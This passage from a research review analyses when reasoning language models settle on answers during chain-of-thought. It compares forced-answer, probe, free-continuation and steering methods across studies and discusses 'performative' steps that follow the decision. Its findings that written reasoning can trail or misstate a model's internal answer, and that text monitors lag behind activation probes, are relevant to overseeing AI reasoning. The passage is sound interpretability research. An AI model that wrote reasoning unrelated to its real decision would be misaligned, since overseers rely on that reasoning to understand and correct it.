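Under this definition, every step after the commitment point is performative, because the model could already have given the correct answer. If B is correct, the performative steps include step 3, which changes the forced answer back to A, and step 4, which restores B. The definition also doesn't depend on the model's final answer. If A were correct, the commitment point would be step 1, and all seven later steps would count as performative even though they led the model to B.

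Dalton requires the answer to last:

commitment point = first cut from which every forced answer is correct

If B is the correct answer, this puts the commitment point at cut 4. A trace that ends in a wrong answer has no commitment point. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies a similar test to wrong answers, using multiple-choice questions about images. Its target is the option the model finally chose, and its checkpoints are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the trace. In the A/B trace, those checkpoints would be cuts 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, where the forced answers are A, B, B, B and B. The return to A at cut 3 falls between two checkpoints, so the commitment point would move from cut 4 to cut 2. Wide spacing can also make a commitment point later by moving it to the next checkpoint.

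Scalena and colleagues look for the largest single rise in confidence:

commitment boundary = the step i with the largest value of confidence(i) − confidence(i − 1)

Here that is step 5, with a rise of 0.30. They also sort the cuts into stages, using a threshold halfway between the first and last confidence:

threshold = confidence(0) + ½ × (confidence after the full trace − confidence(0))

The threshold in the A/B trace is 0.645. A cut at or below it is a no-guess. A cut above it is a final-guess if the forced answer matches the answer after the full trace, and a mid-guess otherwise. Cuts 0 to 4 are therefore no-guesses, although the model already gives B at cut 4. A factor of 0.4 instead of ½ would lower the threshold to 0.576, making cut 3 a mid-guess of A and cut 4 a final-guess of B, but the boundary would stay at step 5.

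Every trace has a largest rise, even one in which confidence climbs almost evenly, so the boundary is informative only if that rise is much larger than the others. The median ratio of the largest rise to the second largest was 4.6 in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, but the ratio in the A/B trace is only 1.5.

The location of the boundary also depends on which answer's probability one tracks. Scalena and colleagues define confidence as the probability of whichever answer the model currently favours, but elsewhere describe it as the probability of the final answer. At cut 1, the probability of B can be anywhere from 0 to 0.35, so it rises by between 0.20 and 0.55 at step 2. If one tracks only B, the boundary could fall at step 2 instead of step 5.

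The 98% test comes from Bogdan and colleagues and shows uncertainty that a forced answer does not. If interrupted at cut 5, the model would answer B with a confidence of 0.92, but at least one in 50 continuations still ends in another answer.

This test is noisy near its threshold. With 100 continuations, at least 99 must agree to exceed 98%. A point with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 19% of the time, and a point with a true rate of 99% would fail about 26% of the time. The test can show roughly where in a long trace the answers converge, but it can't reliably identify the exact sentence.

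### Preferences over a fixed set of answers

Free continuation also depends on how the sampling program picks tokens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that a model which always takes the most probable next token will reproduce the rest of its trace from any point. All continuations would then agree from the start, regardless of what the model had worked out. For the same reason, less random sampling will usually move the commitment point earlier.

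Their finite-answer theory avoids sampling. At every token, they compute the probability that the model would write each of a fixed set of answers next, using set phrases such as the closing line of the expected response. For a yes-or-no question, the comparison reduces to one number:

δ(t) = log probability of "yes" after token t − log probability of "no" after token t

Positive values favour yes and negative values favour no. If these are the only two options, the probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)), so a δ of 2 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.88. The theory then dates two events:

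- Answer onset is the first token at which a program can read the answer from the text.
- Commitment time is the first token before onset at which the model favours the answer it will eventually give, δ is at least 2 in size, and the favoured answer doesn't change again before onset.

The lead is the distance between them, in tokens:

lead = answer onset − commitment time

Zhang and colleagues measured this in 352 responses from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In the basic task, the model decided whether the sum of four numbers was even. It stated its verdict at token 43 on average, and had committed to it an average of 17 tokens earlier. In a task that compared two sums, the mean lead was 31 out of about 37 tokens. When the model got a comparison wrong, it had usually still committed to its answer before stating it. The theory can therefore be used to find when the model commits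 to its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

A human reader could also have known the answer before the verdict. The basic task had the model fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. The program read only the verdict, but the fourth line already gives the answer in other words, and the last digit of the total reveals it before that. The median lead was 10 tokens, roughly the length of the last two lines. In a stricter rerun, the mean lead fell to 3.5 tokens, little more than the length of the label in front of the verdict. In many of these responses, the model's preference may have stabilised only once the answer was clear from the text.

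The A/B trace can't show the lead because it gives only the probability of the favoured answer at each cut, not where B first appears in the text.

### Readable, settled and irreversible answers

The answer a model would give partway through its reasoning may change at the next step. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that counts the model as committed once the absolute value of δ reaches 2 and its last three available signs agree. In the basic task, the rule triggered almost immediately, but the answer it picked matched the final verdict only 52% of the time, so the model's strong early preference barely predicted its later answer. Rules tuned on other responses picked correctly 89 to 100% of the time, but three of the four triggered only after at least 65% of the response was complete.

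Forced answers can also be wrong when the model is able to answer correctly. Dalton found that models could often add two numbers correctly straight after the question, but got fewer sums right when interrupted mid-trace. Their accuracy recovered near the end. An interrupted model may output the partial result it is working on. The requirement that every later forced answer be correct would then place commitment late in the trace, even for a sum the model could do from the start.

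Parekh and Goyal distinguish when a model reaches its answer from whether the written premises entail that answer and whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. A valid proof can continue long after its answer is available, and a short invalid proof may stop exactly when the model reaches its answer. Knowing when a model commits, by any test, therefore doesn't establish how good its reasoning is or what causal role that reasoning plays.

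A settled answer is not necessarily irreversible. The tests measure whether the answer changes when the trace continues undisturbed. In Garcia's test on traces that the model had written itself, editing one sentence usually changed an answer that had lasted to the end of the trace. A claim of irreversibility therefore has to specify what kind of change the answer withstands, since an answer may survive a few altered numbers but not a flat contradiction.

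Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the closing phrase they use to force an answer pushes the model towards one it might otherwise have reconsidered, and they call the result a "useful but not exhaustive notion of commitment".

### Late steps that stabilise an answer

If a model can represent an answer before committing to it, a late step may matter because it commits the model to that answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue for this possibility in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, using models that do their intermediate reasoning without text. One design, Coconut, feeds the model's last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. The other, CODI, is trained to align such states with those of a model that reasons in text. The models in the study took six of these latent steps before answering.

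Li and colleagues stopped the models early to find the first step from which they could produce the correct answer. On commonsense questions, most of the correct answers that the models could produce at any step were available within the first few. On GSM8K, several models gained further correct answers up to the sixth step. In a separate experiment, they replaced one latent state with zeros, ran the later steps, and counted how often the answer changed. For several models on GSM8K, the answer changed in 10 to 20% of cases or more, depending on the step.

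They also compared two ways of measuring the models' support for yes and no on questions where repeated runs had reached both answers. They measured the probability of the less favoured answer, which is high while both remain possible. This probability was low from the first step when scored with the model's usual answer format. It stayed higher, and dropped at the last step, when scored with a probe that read each latent state in a separate context. The output therefore favoured one answer early, while the internal states still carried support for the other.

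Li and colleagues conclude that a model can be sensitive to a late step because that step stabilises an answer already present. Their models had no written answer line, so copying one can't explain the sensitivity. But the evidence for stabilisation is indirect. The effect of removing a step often peaked in the middle rather than at the end, and setting a state to all zeros may disrupt the computation in ways unrelated to stabilising an answer. A more direct test would remove step 5 only on problems whose answer is readable by, say, step 3.

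In the A/B trace, step 5 raises the confidence in B from 0.62 to 0.92. If an experimenter removed that step and the model went back to A, step 5 would look like the point of decision, although the model had already given B at cut 4. The most influential step can be one that keeps the model from changing its answer, so a late step's effect doesn't show when the model chose that answer, even if the effect is real and involves no copying.

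### Choosing a method and choosing an answer

In the 5! trace, the model has settled on a method once it has written the expansion, but its forced answer there is still wrong. The 98% test could place commitment at that point, while every test based on forced answers would place it later. The order is reversed in the A/B trace, where the continuations agree last, so neither kind of test consistently places commitment earlier than the other.

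Choosing a method fixes the answer only if the model then carries the method out reliably and doesn't abandon it. In the binary-digit problem, the answer kept shifting long after the model had chosen the right method. An answer can also be fixed before the model chooses a method. In Du and colleagues' model, an expert's opinion in the prompt almost entirely determined the verdict.

In work on activations, "late" can also refer to the final layers of the model. A model passes information through all its layers to compute each token, including the first token of the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the probability of the answer often rises sharply near the final layers. This rise can happen while the model is still writing the early steps, so it is not evidence that the last steps determined the answer.

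### Does "commit" mean more than a steady probability?

On a deflationary reading, saying that a model has committed to B means only that the probability of B is high and has stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues come close to this view. They describe their measure as a forecast or a "revealed continuation preference" and say they are not making any broader claim about belief.

One argument for it is that some of the stability follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 98% of free continuations from some cut end in B and 2% end elsewhere. Some of them may pass through a later point where the probability of B has fallen to 50% or less. At least half of the continuations from such a point end elsewhere, so if more than 4% passed through one, more than 2% would end elsewhere, which contradicts the starting figure. B therefore stays more likely than not throughout at least 96% of continuations, and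 no special state of the model is needed to explain this.

Most of the tests also depend on what happens later in the trace. In the A/B trace, the model gives B with a confidence of 0.55 at cut 2 and 0.62 at cut 4. By the test of lasting answers, only the second is a commitment, because the model went back to A after the first. If the trace had ended after step 2, the same state of the model would have counted as a commitment. "Commitment" in this sense describes the whole trace rather than something the model did at that moment.

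But the arithmetic doesn't cover forced answers. A model could answer B with a confidence of 0.9 whenever someone interrupted it at one step and still reliably drop B at the next, as the early preferences in the basic even-or-odd task suggest. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence after the boundary stayed above the halfway threshold in all the traces they analysed, although they had kept only traces in which reasoning clearly raised confidence. When forced answers do stop changing, the text alone may explain why, since every later forced answer can use a result that is already written down. An internal state adds to this explanation only if it predicts which answers will last when the text and the current confidence do not.

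Comparing mid-guesses with final-guesses is one way to look for a state of commitment. Both are confident answers, but the model later drops only the mid-guesses. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the stages using the model's activations up to that point. Depending on the model and benchmark, the probes predicted a final-guess before that stage began in 0 to 21% of traces, so they seldom labeled an answer as final when the model would later drop it. They were less accurate about timing, identifying the exact start of the stage in at most 27% of traces, with a median delay of 3 to 47% of the trace.

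Part of that success may come from confidence alone. The mid-guesses of GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500 had an average probability of only 0.69, and many traces had no mid-guesses. Comparing mid-guesses and final-guesses of equal confidence would show whether the activations hold any further sign that an answer will last. Parekh and Goyal report that their probe separates steps before and after their commitment point even better. Given a random step from each group, it ranks the later one higher 92 to 99% of the time. But their label changes only once per trace, so a probe that only tracked progress through the trace would also do well.

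If an internal state keeps the answer stable, altering that state should make the answer less stable. Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction associated with the opposite answer. At the strongest setting, δ moved by 0.115 on average, while its typical distance from the point of indifference was 2.58, and none of the final answers changed. Dalton tried to reverse a carry in addition by swapping parts of the activations between matched problems. This produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases at an early stage of the model's training and in 12.5% at the final stage. Copying over the activations of eight whole tokens never produced it. These failures may mean only that the information is spread over more tokens and layers than the interventions reached, and a carry is also not the same as a settled answer.

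*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a larger effect. Removing the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. But that direction helps the model write the answer, so removing it could have the same effect even if the model was about to drop that answer. An intervention would be evidence for commitment in the stronger sense if it made the model give up a final guess and reason its way to a different answer, with the text up to that point unchanged.

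## When models commit: from before the first step to the last

Studies place the point at which a model commits to an answer anywhere from before the trace begins to its last few words. The A/B trace showed that the choice of test alone can change the estimate considerably, so an early estimate in one study doesn't necessarily contradict a late one in another. The estimate also depends on the task, its difficulty, the model family and the selection of traces.

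### Before the first step

If a model commits before it writes anything, its state at that point should already predict the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such a state in five instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a social behavior is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

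Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning trace begins. They averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, then subtracted the average for those it answered with no. The result is a direction, and a new question scores higher the more closely its activations align with it. The AUC (area under the curve) in the table is the probability that a question the model will answer with yes scores higher than one it will answer with no, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

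| Task | AUC before the trace, five models | Mean accuracy without trace (%) | Mean accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Social behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6 | 78.2 |

On anachronisms and social behavior, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the first step. The models sampled their traces with some randomness, so the predictions could not have been this accurate if chance events in the trace had often changed the answer. The direction also doesn't just track the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got 23% of the anachronism questions wrong and still had an AUC of 0.997, so the direction must have predicted most of its mistakes, unless many of them were responses without a readable answer.

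The AUC was lowest on logical deduction, where the trace also helped most. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that the models work out those answers during the trace. But Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from its trace on this task (24 points), also had the highest AUC, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC, 0.688. Its accuracy was only 62%, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe can predict. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model settles on its answer later or that its answer varies at random.

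When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction, the answer often flipped. Pushes of the same size in random directions had less effect, although at high strength they also approached a 50% flip rate, which is what guessing between two options would produce. In a reasoning model, flips were rare with either kind of direction. The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer. It doesn't show that the state before the first step had already fixed the answer, because the push continued at every token after the prompt. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would test that.

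Removing the trace is closer to a test of commitment. For each combination of model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses and replaced the trace with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. But with two options, a model that guessed would repeat its answer half the time, so a 20% change could mean that it was guessing in 40% of cases.

Replacing the trace with a misleading one also changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though a probe could predict the original answers almost perfectly beforehand. A trace can thus strongly influence an answer that the model would have given anyway.

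### Early on recall questions, later on multistep ones

Much larger reasoning models also commit at different points on different tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions usually need several steps of reasoning. At successive points in each trace, the researchers predicted the model's eventual answer using a probe on the activations, a forced answer, and a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

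On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided the traces into twentieths and compared how fast each method improved:

performativity rate = average size of (slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy)

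They calculated the same rate for forced answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the probe and the monitor improve together. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate is 35 to 50 times as high on MMLU-Redux as on GPQA-Diamond, but for GPT-OSS 120B it is only about twice as high. The rate alone doesn't show when a model settles on an answer, because it depends just as much on when the model reveals that answer. It is high when the probe identifies the answer before the monitor does.

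The savings from stopping early come closer to showing when a model commits. Boppana and colleagues stopped the models once the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. At best, then, the answer was usable after about 20% of the text on MMLU-Redux and about 70% on GPQA-Diamond.

They attribute the contrast to difficulty, but the two benchmarks also test different things, recall and reasoning. Comparing models on the same MMLU-Redux questions better separates difficulty from the type of task. For the smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while for the full model it was accurate almost at once. The full model probably committed earlier because it could already recall more of the answers. But the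 distilled versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had largely similar curves, so commitment doesn't move steadily earlier with size. The full model also differs from the distilled ones in architecture and training.

All these curves are averages over many traces, and averaging can hide sudden commitment. If every trace jumped from a guess to certainty at a single step, and that step were equally likely to fall anywhere in the trace, the average would still rise in a straight line.

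### Around the middle

Scalena and colleagues placed the commitment boundary of each trace at its largest single rise in confidence, using MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. The boundary typically fell after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, depending on the benchmark, and after 43 to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the model family affects the boundary more than difficulty does, although GPT-OSS-20B's boundary still moved by up to 25 points between benchmarks.

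The disagreement with *Reasoning Theater* over difficulty may come from how Scalena and colleagues selected traces. They dropped every trace for which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes most of the easy questions, on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment, and so leaves less variation in difficulty to affect when the model commits.

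The filter also makes the average commitment point later. Suppose a model commits before the first step on 60 of 100 problems and halfway through the trace on the other 40. The average position is 0.20 over all the problems, but 0.50 over the 40 that the filter keeps. The filter also excludes nearly all wrong final answers, so the results don't show when models commit to wrong answers.

Part of the gap between the two models may come from how much they write after settling on an answer. If two models settle after 500 tokens, but one then writes 2,000 more and the other 300, the boundary falls at 20% of the first trace and about 63% of the second. Relative position therefore can't distinguish a model that settles earlier from one that writes more afterward.

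On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged 688 tokens when they contained a confident answer that the model later dropped, and 306 when they went straight to the final answer. Different traces for the same problem tended to contain the same dropped answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 between two traces' sets (1 would mean identical sets). How the model commits to an answer therefore depends partly on the problem.

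Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same GPT-OSS-20B on a very different task. The model moves through a small grid, where it must collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each turn, it sees the whole grid, reasons, and chooses to go left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move at up to 80 points in each reasoning trace. They counted it as committed from the first point after which its preferred move never changed, whether or not that move was good.

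Across 1,276 decisions, the median position of commitment was 0.49. The model switched its preferred move 6.0 times on average before committing. In 8.9% of cases where it gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it still switched at least once afterward. The switches seldom came from a better reading of the grid. Okcu and colleagues asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door at various points, and any of its answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of 682 switches.

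Commitment came later in longer traces. The median commitment point was 0.32 of the way through the trace in the shortest quarter (at most 642 tokens) and 0.60 in the longest (at least 2,605 tokens). Half of the short traces therefore reached commitment within about 205 tokens, while half of the long ones took more than 1,500. This means the extra text in long traces did not all come after the decision. Harder decisions probably lead to both more reasoning and later commitment, although length is only an indirect measure of difficulty.

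The model's initial bias also affects when it appears to commit. Before any reasoning, it already favored moving right. When it ultimately moved right, that move had an average starting probability of 0.66. When it ultimately moved up or down, the chosen move had started at an average of only 0.14. Of the four directions, right had the earliest median commitment position (0.39) and down had the latest (0.61). A model whose final choice matches its initial bias can seem to have decided early even if its reasoning was no faster.

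If the probability of the chosen move must also stay above 0.8, the median commitment point in the same traces rises from 0.49 to 0.65. The written conclusion comes later still. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could identify a sentence that concluded in favor of the eventual move, with no other move mentioned afterwards. That sentence came a median of 523 tokens after the forced moves had settled.

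Okcu and colleagues describe commitment as gradual, while Scalena and colleagues found mostly sharp jumps in the same model. Averaging across traces explains some of the difference, but not the repeated switches within single traces. The tasks may explain more, because a mathematical answer often becomes available only when a calculation ends, whereas the model can favor one of four moves at any point. The mathematics study also selected traces with a large overall gain in confidence.

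### Near the end

Dalton found that models committed much later on addition, a task they could often do without a reasoning trace. The traces came from three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, and covered 77 sums of four- or six-digit numbers. Each version of the model gave forced answers on its own traces and on those of the other two.

In every combination of writer and reader, at most 18.8% of traces had a lasting correct answer by the halfway point, and at most 44.4% had one by 80% of the trace. By the end, the share ranged from 40.0% to 84.4% across combinations. Some of the remaining traces ended in a wrong answer. Others may have committed only in the last unit of reasoning, which Dalton left out and which often stated the answer.

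In a separate experiment with 100 shorter sums, the point at which the models count as committed depends heavily on the test used. With no reasoning trace, the earliest and latest versions of the model got 99% and 98% of the sums right. They got only 17 to 22% right after two thirds of a trace, and 89 to 96% after a complete one. Parekh and Goyal's test requires only one correct forced answer, so by that test the models would have committed before the first step on nearly every sum, but by Dalton's test they can't have committed before the two-thirds point on at least 78% of them.

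The low scores in the middle may come partly from models reporting partial results, but the early correct answers were not always final. On ten sums, the earliest version wrote a trace that ended in a wrong answer, although both it and the latest version could answer correctly without reasoning. When Dalton gave them these traces up to the final answer, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten and the latest on seven. The model could therefore give the correct answer to these sums at the start, but it hadn't committed to it.

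In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied when models work out each value in a chain of equations. One problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. Following worked examples, the model writes B = 5 and then A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer, and noted where a probe first identified its variable's value in more than 90% of new problems.

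For Qwen2.5-7B on problems of this form, the best probe on activations in the question identified A in 17.9% of cases and B in 50.5%. Probe accuracy for B passed the 90% threshold in the equation that states its value, but accuracy for A passed it only in the last equation of the trace. Across five levels of complexity, the best probe accuracy for the final answer was 17 to 36% before the trace and 95 to 100% during it. In eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, probes also identified the final answer only in the last equation on problems of this form. When problems included an unnecessary third variable, probes never reliably identified its value from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, which suggests that the model calculated only what it needed.

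Kudo and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a different problem. After the model had written its trace, replacing activations in the trace could change the final answer, but replacing those in the question could not. The answer depended mainly on the later part of the trace. In this case, the steps that influence the answer late are also where the model calculates it, and the probes independently support that timing. Garcia's results also fit this pattern, since models interrupted after the first step could seldom answer school mathematics problems.

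A failed linear probe doesn't show that a model couldn't answer, though. Dalton also trained linear probes at the end of the prompt, and for the digits of the sum they did slightly worse than always guessing the most common digit. Yet when asked for the answer alone, the same models were right on 79 to 87% of the sums they completed. A model that has to answer immediately computes further as it writes the answer, while the probe can use only what is already in the activations. Kudo and colleagues' models may therefore not have calculated the answer before the trace, even if they could have answered immediately when asked.

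Models can also change their answers late on tasks that involve no calculation. In a five-day research project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz gave 92 invented criminal cases to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and forced a verdict after every sentence. They tracked the same kind of difference as Zhang and colleagues' δ, here between innocent and guilty. They report that the verdict often changed late, sometimes in the last few sentences, but they give an example rather than a rate.

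In the example, police have found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's apartment, well above the 28 grams at which the law presumes he meant to sell it. He says it was for his own use. When the model mentioned the quantity and the equipment in the apartment, the forced verdict moved sharply towards guilty. When the next sentence gave his explanation that he used the scale for his diet, the forced verdict moved back to neutral. These swings may reflect the latest argument more than a change in the model's overall judgment. Letting the model continue freely from the same two points would show whether the swings last until its final verdict.

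### Which dates can be compared

| Study | Task | Test of commitment | Selection | Position of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Probe predicts the eventual answer | Readable answers | Before the trace on two of four tasks |
| Boppana and colleagues | Multiple choice | Probe or forced answer matches the eventual one | No filter for easy questions | Near the start on recall, later on reasoning |
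| Scalena and colleagues | Mathematics, logic, science | Largest rise in confidence | Only traces in which reasoning clearly helped | 0.13–0.23 (Gemma), 0.43–0.68 (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| Okcu and colleagues | Moves in a grid | Forced move never changes again | Good and bad moves | Median 0.49 |
| Dalton | Addition | Forced answer stays correct | Complete traces, right or wrong | At most 44.4% of traces by 0.80 |
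| Kudo and colleagues | Chained equations | Probe identifies the answer in over 90% of cases | Problems the models nearly always solve | Last equation |
| JeaniceK and colleagues | Criminal verdicts | Forced verdict changes | Mainly ambiguous cases | Sometimes in the last sentences |

Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters offers the best comparison between tasks, because Cox and colleagues and Kudo and colleagues both applied linear probes to it before the reasoning trace began. The probes predicted its judgments about anachronisms and social behavior almost perfectly, but identified at most 36% of its final answers to the equations. The scales differ, since the judgments have two possible answers and the equations have ten, and the two versions of the model may have been trained differently. Still, these differences don't easily explain such a large gap. A model can often judge plausibility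 or acceptability right away, but it seems to work out a chain of equations as it writes.

Evidence on difficulty is more reliable within a study than between studies. The distilled R1 models and the full model answered the same questions under the same test, though they differed in training and architecture as well as size. In the grid, the model and the test stayed the same, but the model determined how long each trace was. Both comparisons suggest that models commit later when a problem is harder for them.

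Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B, which come from different model families, can be compared on the same benchmark with the same test. However, the filter depends on which problems each model can solve without reasoning, so it may have kept different problems for each. A fairer comparison would use only problems that neither model can solve without reasoning, and would report the number of tokens before the boundary as well as the boundary's relative position.

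GPT-OSS-20B's median of 0.49 in the grid lies within its range of 0.43 to 0.68 on the reasoning benchmarks. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the tasks, tests and selection all differ. Gemma's early boundary and the late commitment on addition problems are even less comparable, because they come from different models and tasks, and the two tests define commitment differently.

None of the dates in the table was measured by free continuation, which could reverse their order. The models solved Kudo and colleagues' equations nearly every time, so almost all continuations would agree from the first token, before the model had done the calculation. In the ambiguous criminal cases, continuations would have to disagree at the start, because JeaniceK and colleagues classed a case as ambiguous only if three to seven of ten traces ended in each verdict. This selection rules out commitment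 before the first step in those cases.

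## What steps do after the answer has settled

Many traces continue long after the model has committed to its answer. If these later steps could not affect the answer, any step that did affect it would have to come before commitment, so a late step's influence would be good evidence of a late decision. Several studies describe post-commitment steps as having little or no effect, but most of their experiments show only that the model doesn't need these steps, which may still be able to change the answer.

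### Corrupting numbers on either side of the boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested how late text affects GPT-OSS-20B's answers, using its traces for AIME 2025. They altered a share of the numbers in each trace by adding or subtracting 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they cut the trace at the commitment boundary and altered numbers before the cut. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

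| Text up to the boundary | Text after the boundary | Same answer, 20% of numbers altered (%) | Same answer, 50% of numbers altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Removed | 61 | 27 |
| Intact | Altered | 95 | 72 |
| Altered | Intact | Not tested | Not tested |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the boundary has little to no impact on the answer. The 20% condition supports this conclusion, but altering half the numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Removing the same text while keeping the earlier part intact changed none of the answers in the traces they kept. The model evidently doesn't need this text, but false numbers in it can still override a result the model has already reached. Some of the 28% may come from the model copying an altered answer, because the text after the boundary probably states the answer and the corruption would sometimes have changed it.

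The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the two parts of the trace. Scalena and colleagues kept the earlier part intact when they altered the later one, but removed the later part when they altered the earlier one, so the model had intact reasoning to rely on only in the first case. Testing the condition in the last row would make the comparison fair. In Garcia's experiments with smaller models, a correct answer line almost entirely made up for corrupted reasoning. If intact later text did the same here, altering the earlier part would look nearly harmless too.

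### Hedging and early stopping

The text after the boundary often reads like active reasoning. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" in their first three words, using traces from three models on three benchmarks. These words were about as common after the boundary as before it. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the models, but no word shifted consistently in all three. So a reader can't tell from such wording whether the answer has settled.

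If the text after the boundary contributes nothing, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. Scalena and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B when a probe on its activations predicted that the answer was final. On MATH-500, where full traces gave 80% accuracy, stopping at the first such prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy, a drop of about nine percentage points. Waiting for five predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The worst result was on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and only 6% of the tokens were saved.

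The probe sometimes stopped the model too early, in 3 to 20% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces depending on the benchmark, so these losses don't show that the text after the boundary was useful. They do show that stopping early in practice lowers accuracy more than the forced answers suggest, because a system that stops a model has to estimate where the boundary is.

### Replacing late steps with unrelated text

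*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* estimated at each step whether the model had committed to the correct answer and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The estimate used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into token probabilities as if they were its final output. The model counted as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on a graph-planning task called ProsQA, to 92%.

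At 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimated probability changed by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The researchers call these confabulated steps and interpret them as text the model writes after it has settled on its answer. But their definition also covers steps where the answer is already in the text and the estimate is still low. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer tended to appear in the text before the estimate detected it. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the estimate was not at least two steps ahead of the text. In those traces, few steps can lie between commitment and the stated answer, so many of the confabulated steps may not be post-commitment steps.

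To check whether confabulated steps affect the answer, the researchers examined 1,704 of them in 314 traces and found that the committed answer never changed. That result was close to guaranteed, since they had selected steps where the probability stayed nearly constant.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different problem's trace, kept everything else, and had the model answer. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Replacing a nearby step instead lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step that was not confabulated lowered it by 2.1. The confabulated steps therefore mattered less, but all three losses were small, which suggests that almost any single step in these traces can be replaced with little effect on accuracy. As the researchers note, the comparison steps often came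 after commitment too, so the experiment does not compare text before commitment with text after it.

The near-zero average for confabulated steps also combines steps that help on one task with steps that hurt on another. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories such as wumpuses, replacing the step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The researchers attribute this drop to how closely the steps depend on one another. On a task that involves tracking shuffled objects, the same replacement raised accuracy by 9.7 points.

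The researchers also cut traces at the confabulated step where the estimated probability of the correct answer was highest. Forced answers were correct 7.8 points more often there than after a cut at a random step, as expected given how they chose the step. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points overall, with none on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. They suggest that on such tasks the model may still be computing its answer at the supposedly empty step.

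The researchers also caution that the estimate may capture commitment to the answer's wording rather than knowledge of the solution. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B has to find a minimum and writes an inequality that ends in 16, the correct answer. The estimate is 0.00 at that step and jumps to 1.00 at the next, where the model writes that the minimum is 16.

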